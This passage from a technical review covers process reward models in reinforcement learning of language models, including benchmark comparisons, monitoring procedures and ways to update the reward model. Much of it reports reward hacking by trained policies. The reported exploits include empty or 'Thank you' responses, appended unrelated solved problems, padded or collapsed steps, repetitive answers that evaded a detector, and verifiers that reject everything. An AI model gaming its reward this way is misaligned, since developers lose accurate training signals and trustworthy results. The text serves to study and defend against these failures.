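| Answer key | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM with minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM with minimum, plus an answer key for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The combined reward led for all three policies, but the 53.3% should be read with caution. Nearly all of its five-point lead over the answer key comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the policy trained on the combined reward solved 33 and the one trained on the answer key solved 24. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint. The gain in speed may matter more, since training with the PRM reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the updates.

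Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed. In one, the PRM's reward kept rising after update 270 while accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. This PRM scores text from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect that no solution follows. An answer key for about 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent this failure. The unsupervised PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues eventually failed in much the same way.

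But an answer key doesn't fully prevent exploitation. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards and kept the partial answer key. At update 361, some long, highly repetitive responses matched the key and earned full reward. By update 365, training had collapsed. They tried giving such responses zero reward, but the policy learned forms of repetition that their detector missed.

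### ScalePRM as a reward

In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, rewards from a PRM trained on voted judge labels improved a model more than rewards from an answer key. They first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to put its steps and answer in marked fields, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The reward was the PRM's final yes or no on the whole solution. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4% with the PRM that explains its verdicts, 44.1% with the one that doesn't, and 43.9% with the answer key.

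Those figures come from one answer per problem, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Averaged over 16 answers per problem, the explaining PRM still leads the answer key by 3.7 points (45.1% to 41.4%), so luck in sampling answers doesn't explain the lead.

Getting there took several repairs, because the policy found a different exploit for each form of the reward.

The policy attempted the real problem, then added an unrelated problem with a correct solution. The process reward model (PRM) evaluated the added solution and accepted the response. Within 50 to 100 updates, the reward had reached its maximum and accuracy had fallen to nearly zero. A format check fixed this by giving zero reward unless the response has exactly one answer field and one boxed answer, with nothing after them.

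Under the mixed reward, the policy can raise its score by adding trivial steps. A three-step solution with one wrong step gets 0.27 from the step term, and adding seven trivial correct steps raises that to 0.36. The policy split simple additions into several lines, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270. The filter also became less effective, because the PRM missed more errors in longer solutions. Penalizing steps addresses the problem, and rewarding only the final verdict removes the incentive to add them.

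**Collapsing to one step.** Another mixture divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A correct step then earned 0.33 in a three-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, so the policy put the whole solution into one step. The remedy was again to add a step penalty or to use only the final verdict as the reward.

On three of the benchmarks, the filter reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict and 38.0% for the answer key. Step labels may therefore help once the exploits are under control.

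All the runs used one 7-billion-parameter policy from the Qwen family, whose scores can rise even under meaningless rewards. That is unlikely to explain the gain here, because accuracy stayed flat when Rahman and colleagues ran a control with coin-toss rewards. A stronger objection is that the PRM has 14 billion parameters and learned from a 32-billion-parameter judge, so some of the gain could come from the larger models' knowledge, which an answer key can't supply. The PRM also has to write an explanation for every attempt, so each update takes more compute than it would with an answer key. Nobody has shown that the lead holds with a much stronger policy or outside mathematics.

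### What the large laboratories use

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 viewed PRMs much less favourably. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that they used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and retraining them would take a lot of compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, reports that they also objected to PRMs because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". They abandoned tree search partly because the value model that guides it was too hard to train, so the policy could not keep improving through search.

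These conclusions come from early attempts in one project, not controlled comparisons, but PURE's results support the concern about reward hacking. Its PRM-only run failed at update 270, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates. DeepSeek-R1 did use preference-based reward models for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer training with them risked reward hacking.

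The conclusion about tree search looks less settled. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against an answer key. Among failed attempts, it learns from the one in which the policy was most confident, and this scored 0.86 points higher than picking a failed attempt at random.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains a separate specialist for each domain with GRPO. Programs and test cases still supply the reward where they can check the result. For other tasks, the policy itself now acts as the judge and scores the whole trajectory against a rubric. The policy also receives reinforcement learning on its judging, and according to the report, this requires only a small set of human annotations.

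Training then distills more than ten specialists into one final model. The final model generates its own attempts, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. This gives feedback on every token, far denser than a PRM's, and needs no step labels because the feedback comes from a stronger policy's probabilities.

Other companies have reported using similar ingredients. In their 2026 primer, Li and colleagues find that training on long worked solutions, distillation, checkable rewards, reward models and GRPO-style updates recur across the public reports on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5, Qwen3, Mistral's Magistral, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. These reports all date from 2025, so they are weaker evidence of what the companies do now. Li and colleagues also warn that such reports can't show which ingredient caused a gain, since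 two laboratories can use the same algorithm with very different problems and checkers.

### PRPO and PRISM

Two methods from 2026 bear on the objections that steps are hard to define and hard to judge. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, don't rely on the policy to mark its own steps. They cut each response at the five tokens where the policy's next-token distribution has the highest entropy, at least ten tokens apart, and have a PRM score each piece. The advantage of every token in a piece with score *r* is

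$$A = \frac{r - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R)$$

where *R* is the outcome reward and *R̄* is its average over the group. The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a quarter of the attempts succeed. A piece that scores 0.9 gets 1.38 + 0.75 = 2.13 in a correct attempt and 1.38 − 0.25 = 1.13 in a wrong one.

The outcome term cannot fall below −1, so any piece that scores above about 0.79 gets a positive advantage, even when the answer is wrong. If the PRM misses an error and scores that piece above this threshold, training reinforces the error.

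On MATH-500, PRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 64.4%, from 61.2% with ordinary GRPO. Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward reached 64.0%, and PURE reached 64.2%, so PRPO beat them by only one or two problems out of 500. Most of the gain seems to come from having a PRM at all. Each PRPO update took 80.8 seconds, compared with 46.8 for ordinary GRPO, so GRPO could have made about 1.7 times as many updates in the same time.

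The position of the cuts mattered far more than the formula. Cutting into equal lengths gave 29.8%, and cutting at random gave 2.4%. This sensitivity is worrying and supports the objection that steps are hard to define. Ding, Lv and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on process advantages alone, and its responses became short, meaningless strings.

PRISM changes the PRM instead. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that PRMs accept too many wrong steps because their training data consists mostly of correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does well on ProcessBench but accepts 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. PRISM retrains this model on pairs of right and wrong steps that follow the same prefix, with the loss −log σ(*r*<sup>+</sup> − *r*<sup>−</sup>), where σ is the logistic function and *r*<sup>+</sup> and *r*<sup>−</sup>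 are the scores of the right and wrong steps. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

PRM800K yielded about 26,000 such pairs. Taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix produced 220,000 without new labels. After "3 × 12 = 36", for example, "So she needs 4 bags" would count as wrong because it comes too early. This produces difficult examples, but it may also teach the PRM to penalise a capable policy that skips steps.

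The share of wrong steps accepted fell to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade with a result about best-of-N. If a fraction *p* of solutions is correct, and a yes-or-no reward model accepts a fraction α of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction β of the correct ones, then with very many samples the chosen solution is correct with probability

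$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

If the false-positive rate α is 0, the limit on accuracy is 1 however many correct solutions the model rejects. Any α above zero lowers that limit, and false negatives then lower it further. If the PRMBench rates applied to whole solutions and *p* were 0.3, reducing false positives at the expense of more false negatives would still help, raising the limit from 37% to 44%. *OS-Themis* (2026), which builds rewards for agents that operate graphical interfaces, likewise recommends accepting slightly fewer correct results in order to accept fewer incorrect ones.

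The evidence from training is limited. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM as its reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% for one trained with the original PRM. The PRISM-trained policy did slightly worse than the other on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The comparison includes neither the untrained policy nor one trained with an answer key, so it doesn't establish that either PRM was a useful reward.

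### Monitoring a run

Because training favours whatever the reward overrates, a reward that passed every check beforehand still needs watching. The failures above suggest the following procedure.

1. Set aside about 500 problems with an answer key and never train on them. Measure accuracy at regular intervals, and save a checkpoint each time. With one attempt per problem, the margin of error is about four points.

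2. Use a stricter answer checker for this measurement than for training. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in 12 pairs of runs, one rewarded by a default checker and the other by a strict one. According to the default checker, accuracy in the two groups differed by less than a point on average. The strict checker revealed that two of the default-reward runs were 55 and 63 points below their partners.

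3. Plot the reward on the same chart as held-out accuracy, with the number of steps, response length, repetition, and the shares of empty and cut-off responses. No single curve is enough. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so length alone is not a sign of exploitation.

4. Score a sample of attempts with a second reward model that plays no part in training. It should come from a different model family and from labels on another policy's solutions, or it may share the first model's blind spots. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of judges from several families in this way, and separates errors by the training judge from gaps in the rubric. It also derives a warning signal for early stopping from the policy's own token probabilities.

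5. Have people read attempts that earned a high reward. Draw one sample at random and another from suspicious cases, such as the longest and shortest responses and those on which the two reward models disagree most.

The random sample puts a limit on the fault rate. If a fraction *f* of highly rewarded attempts is faulty, 300 independent checks find no fault with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

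$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

so a clean audit bounds the rate near 1% with 95% confidence. If the readers notice only two faults in three, the bound is 1.5%. It applies only to the checkpoint from which the sample came, and it requires attempts at different problems. An exploit in one attempt per thousand has a 74% chance of escaping all 300 checks. The suspicious cases are more likely to reveal it, although they can't be used to estimate a rate.

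| Warning sign | What it suggests | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Read the wrong answers with the highest rewards |
| Steps multiply while accuracy stays flat | Padding under a sum or a step average | Use the minimum or the final verdict |
| Solutions shrink to one step | The rule divides by the number of steps, or its baseline favours fewer | Change the divisor or baseline |
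| Responses become very short or empty | The PRM rewards harmless openings | Require an answer, and add some answer-key problems |
| Repetitive responses reach the length limit but count as correct | The answer checker ignores everything before the answer | Stop, and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Text appears after the answer | The judge may be scoring a different problem | Enforce the format |
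| Only the training reward model's scores rise | The exploit is specific to that model | Audit the cases where the two models disagree |
| Both models' scores rise while accuracy falls | The models share a blind spot | Find labels from another source |
| The loose checker reports much higher accuracy than the strict one | The policy is exploiting the answer format | Train with the strict checker |

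PURE's collapse took five updates, so an evaluation every 50 updates would have caught it only afterwards. Measuring repetition and length at every update takes almost no compute, and these measurements can trigger an automatic stop. The developer can then return to the last checkpoint where both reward and held-out accuracy were still rising, and correct the rule or retrain the reward model before continuing.

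## Updating the reward as the policy changes

Returning to an earlier checkpoint undoes a collapse, but the policy can find the same exploit again if the reward model has not changed. Training the reward model on new data is a more lasting fix. Developers can create this data before policy training starts, by guessing what the policy might write later, or collect it during training from what the policy writes.

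### Solutions from several policies

The cheapest preparation is to collect solutions from several policies instead of one. If policy *j* writes a fraction *w<sub>j</sub>* of the training steps, its density ratio has a ceiling:

$$\frac{p_j(s)}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(s)} \le \frac{1}{w_j}$$

In the earlier example of a rare error that becomes common, the ratio was 100, because the error made up 0.1% of the old policy's steps and 10% of the new one's. If each policy had generated half of the training data, the error would make up 5.05% of it, and the ratio would fall to about 2.

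The ceiling applies only to policies in the mixture. Developers can't include the policy that will exist after 1,000 updates, so they have to use stand-ins, such as checkpoints from an earlier run. Mixing also doesn't remove policy mismatch when the labels come from rollouts.

There is little direct evidence that mixing helps. Yuan and colleagues found that their implicit PRM improved with more solutions per problem but not with more diverse ones. But they tested the PRM only on choosing among finished solutions, and diversity may matter more when the policy is changing.

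### Writing errors to order

No amount of sampling supplies an error that none of the policies makes, so a program has to write it. The misplaced steps that Agrawal and colleagues used to train PRISM are a cheap version of this, but they cover only one kind of error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, construct a wider range for problems in formal logic:

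1. A program works backwards from a conclusion to build a chain of steps from rule templates. A symbolic prover, which decides whether a statement follows from given facts, checks each step.
2. The program picks a step and injects an error that suits its rule. It may change the conclusion, apply the rule in the wrong direction or alter a fact.
3. The prover recomputes every later step as if the error were true.
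4. The prover tests whether the altered conclusion still follows from the earlier steps. If it does, the program discards the example. Errors of structure, such as a reversed rule, get a different check.
5. The program translates the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background for both.

In the baker's problem, the program could change "36 − 20 = 16" to "36 − 20 = 14". The recomputed ending is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, so she needs 4 bags. This solution would match the answer key, but the constructed label still marks the second step as wrong. If the program had instead written "at least 10 rolls are left", the prover would have rejected the example because that statement is true. Without recomputing, the next line would still divide 16 by 4, and a PRM could learn to look for contradictions between lines instead of the error itself.

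Chi and Wang used PRMs trained on this data to choose among eight answers on seven logic benchmarks. Compared with using the untrained models as selectors, this raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 for Qwen2.5-7B. The best alternatives trained on other data reached 0.575 and 0.610, so the advantage is small. Training on 20,000 of the logic examples also raised the Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2. This shows some transfer to mathematics, but the score is still far below the 31.5 of Math-Shepherd's PRM.

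Because these labels record correctness, they avoid policy mismatch. They improve coverage only for the cases in the templates, and a policy under training can find an exploit that no template covers.

### Training a model to fool the PRM

A second model can search for the errors that a PRM currently misses. In Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a generator rewrites one step of a correct solution from MATH, and the PRM has to judge the result. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and learn by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

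| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator receives a penalty if its step is still correct, which stops it from copying the original. The generator and the PRM take turns training for five updates while the other stays frozen. Half of the PRM's examples are original steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older errors.

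A program checks whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the reference solution on textual similarity, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of operations. This is a weakness because the program could mark a valid step that takes another route as an error, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

Juneja and colleagues report that their adversarial PRM outperformed the strongest competing PRM by an average of 3.4 points when guiding other models' solutions, but at least one average in their results appears to be wrong. Plain means of the five mathematics scores give gains of 1.8 to 2.9 points over a PRM trained with ReST-MCTS. These gains come from problems outside the training source, where better coverage should help. On MATH-500, the adversarial PRM tied with the ReST-MCTS PRM or trailed it by up to 1.8 points.

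Adversarial training also imitates some of the optimisation pressure the PRM will later face. But the generator only edits single steps of sound solutions, so it would not learn to write "Thank you" or append a second problem, as some policies did.

### Relabelling at intervals

During training, developers can label the policy's recent solutions and retrain the reward model on them. If the current policy also writes the rollouts, the new labels correct both the policy mismatch and the gaps in coverage. Running new rollouts from old solutions corrects only the mismatch, because the old solutions contain no new kinds of error. Correctness labels stay valid when the policy changes, so a developer who uses a judge needs to label only the new solutions.

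Each update to the reward model has to use enough rollouts. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentPRM, which trains a policy and a process reward model (PRM) in three alternating rounds. When the PRM was trained on only 10,000 rollouts, its reward kept rising on validation data while the policy's success rate peaked and then fell.

*SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two to three times less compute than labelling every step by checking only two prefixes per solution. The current verifier scores every step, and the largest drop in score marks the suspected first error. The policy then runs rollouts from just before and just after that step. If both sets succeed, the error must come later, and SAPO relabels the suspected step as correct. However, if the largest drop is at step 4 and the real error is in step 7, steps 5 and 6 keep the wrong label.

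Over three rounds, SAPO raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 46.1% to 49.7%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, GRPO did better, at 46.2% to SAPO's 41.6%. More relevant here, agreement between verifiers and policies about where the errors were was highest when both came from the same round.

### A relabelling budget

*SAPO* gives an example with 10,000 problems, ten solutions per problem and eight steps per solution. Labelling all 800,000 prefixes with eight rollouts each takes 6.4 million rollouts. Refreshing 5% of the data means labelling 5,000 new solutions, which takes 320,000 rollouts.

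| Schedule | 1,000 updates | 2,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel everything once | 6.4 million | 6.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Refresh 5% every 100 updates | 3.2 million | 6.4 million | 32 million |
| The same, checking two prefixes per solution | 0.8 million | 1.6 million | 8 million |

The first two schedules require the same amount of labelling over 2,000 updates. After a single relabelling, the reward model becomes increasingly out of date for the rest of the run. The rolling refresh replaces only part of the data at a time, but examples of a new type of error enter the training set within 100 updates. If the error has spread to 10% of the policy's steps, one refresh adds about 4,000 examples of it. The policy supplying that refresh has a density ratio of at most 20, since it generated 5% of the data.

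Even the rolling refresh requires more generation than the training it supports. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts per update, so at eight steps per attempt, 100 updates generate about 410,000 steps. The rollouts for one refresh add about 1.1 million, even though most start partway through a solution. The refresh would therefore almost quadruple the amount of text the policy has to generate.

### Updating on every batch

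PRIME updates its reward model far more often and costs less, because it needs no rollouts from prefixes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use an implicit PRM, which needs only outcome labels. The loop runs as follows:

1. The policy, the PRM and a fixed reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model.
2. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
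3. A program checks the answers against the key. For code, the outcome reward is the share of test cases that pass.
4. The program drops problems on which the policy succeeded too often or too rarely.
5. The PRM and the reference model read the remaining solutions, which gives a process reward for every token.
6. The PRM trains on the same solutions and their outcome labels.
7. The program computes an advantage from the process rewards and another from the outcome rewards, and adds them. Each compares an attempt with the average of the other attempts at the problem.
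8. The policy trains on the combined advantages, and the loop returns to step 2.

In a group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the outcome part is +1 for the correct attempt and −0.33 for each of the others. The process part starts at zero because the PRM and the reference model are initially identical.

After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. It reached the same training reward with 40% as many updates. Each update took longer, 680 seconds instead of 531, but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall.

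To test whether the updates mattered, Cui and colleagues started two runs from the same PRM, already trained on 500,000 solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They froze it in one run and kept updating it in the other. They then paired correct solutions with wrong ones and counted how often the PRM ranked the correct one higher. The frozen PRM was accurate at first but gradually got worse as the policy changed. The updated PRM improved, and the policy trained with it scored higher on the benchmarks.

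A PRM that started as an untrained copy of the policy did better than both. Training the PRM beforehand on half a million solutions from other models was evidently worse than not preparing it, which is a reason not to rely on mixed sampling when the reward model can keep learning.

The accuracy test covers whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the rewards for individual steps stayed accurate. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that an implicit PRM is trained on complete solutions but has to score partial ones. Updating the PRM more often does not remove that mismatch. Outcome labels also can't reveal when the policy exploits the reward but still reaches the right answer.

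### Training the policy and verifier together

*RL Tango* (2025) replaces the implicit PRM, which can't write out its reasoning, with a verifier that judges each step in words and then the whole solution. The verifier is rewarded when its final verdict matches the answer key, so nobody has to label steps. After 40 warm-up updates, the verifier is updated once for every three policy updates. Each step verdict gives the policy a reward of plus or minus 1/*K* in a solution of *K* steps. The weight on these step rewards falls from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, which is a sensible precaution because dividing by the number of steps led one of Rahman and colleagues' policies to write everything as one step.

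Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used as the policy, averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 200 policy updates, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but accuracy on MATH-500 also rose from 74.6% to 81.4%. The comparison is based on the number of policy updates and excludes the compute used to generate the verifier's written judgments. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a modest result for a model that had no step labels.

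In a smaller experiment on joining the last letters of words, the policy did worse with a frozen verifier than with no verifier. But that verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows the harm of bad feedback more than of staleness.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) test this more cleanly in *V1*. They train one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, with test cases deciding which are correct. On all three coding benchmarks, the model became better at judging its own programs when the training pairs came from its current version than when they came from the version before training.

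Joint training also improved the programs. Single-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even though half of the eight samples per problem went to verification.

In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to train a model without an answer key. They start with majority voting, but in their runs its rewards fell from about 95% correct to 80% as the policy's answers converged. To slow this decline, the policy also judges up to eight of the solutions that gave the most common answer, and the program drops the question unless most verdicts are favourable. The policy then trains to accept the most common answer and reject the least common one.

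Rewards stayed more than 90% accurate with this method. Average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with voting alone, and the gain was similar for the one Llama model. For Qwen3-1.7B, most of the gain depended on updating the verifier. When Pan and colleagues froze it, the model averaged 33.4%, compared with 33.1% for voting alone and 36.9% for the full method.

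### How joint training fails

A policy and a verifier that learn from each other can both earn high rewards without solving anything. Singh and colleagues describe an "empty solution loop" in their training. If both programs in a pair are empty, the model can confidently score both as wrong and receive the full verification reward. Since the same model also writes the programs, training then favours more empty ones. They prevented this by using only pairs in which at least one program passes the tests.

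In another of their runs, the model learned to give every program a score of 0.5, which limited its error but did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. They fixed this by giving a reward only when the score was within 0.2 of the true value, so the model had to give a correct program at least 0.8 to earn the reward.

A verifier can also learn to reject everything. In *RL Tango*, most early solutions were wrong, so "incorrect" was usually the right verdict, and the verifier soon gave it every time. *RL Tango* corrects this by giving more weight to the rarer class. When 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. In *CoVerRL*, a version trained without equal numbers of positive and negative examples also learned to reject everything, and the policy's accuracy collapsed as a result.

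Balancing the classes does not correct a mistake that most attempts share. Suppose most attempts at the baker's problem answer 5 bags and only one answers 4. If the verifier accepts 5, the program keeps the question, rewards the attempts that answered 5, and trains the verifier to accept 5 and reject 4. This reinforces the error in both roles. Even late in training, CoVerRL's verifier caught only about half of the wrong majority answers.

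*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that joint training reduces distribution shift but can collapse into shared shortcuts without outside grounding. In *RL Tango* and *V1*, an answer key or a set of tests provides that grounding, because the verifier gets no reward for accepting an answer from the policy that the key or tests show to be wrong.

A small set of known answers may be enough to start training. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model only on science questions with known answers, which make up 1% to 10% of the total. The model writes solutions and strategies for checking them, and a separate, fixed model applies each strategy. A strategy earns a positive reward only if it passes every correct solution, and it earns more for each wrong solution it rejects. Training then moves to questions without known answers, where a solution's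 reward is the share of strategies it passes. Extra reward terms discourage trivial or repetitive strategies. In this second stage, the fixed model is the only outside check, so any blind spot it has will persist.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on whether an answer key exists and how much the policy will change. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, and a short training run with a strong penalty for drifting changes it only a little.

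| | Policy moves little | Policy moves far |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer key, little compute** | Mix sampling policies, then freeze the PRM | Update an implicit PRM on every batch, or train on the key alone |
| **Answer key, ample compute** | Relabel once with the target policy's own rollouts | Train a written verifier jointly, or refresh rollout labels at intervals |
| **No answer key, little compute** | Use a judge's correctness labels on solutions from several policies | Keep the run short |
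| **No answer key, ample compute** | Add constructed or adversarial errors to the judge's labels | Judge fresh solutions at intervals, and pay experts for a small key |

A developer with an answer key can test the reward model during training instead of fixing the refresh schedule in advance. Cui and colleagues tested how well the reward model ranks correct attempts above wrong ones, which requires only attempts that training has already produced. If the reward model ranks 75% of 400 independent pairs correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A fall of ten points is a clear sign that the reward model needs new data, while a steady score is a reason to skip the extra rollouts.

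If a long training run has no answer key, a few hundred expert answers kept out of training are worth buying first. They can't supply the reward, but they can show when the judge has started accepting the policy's wrong answers.
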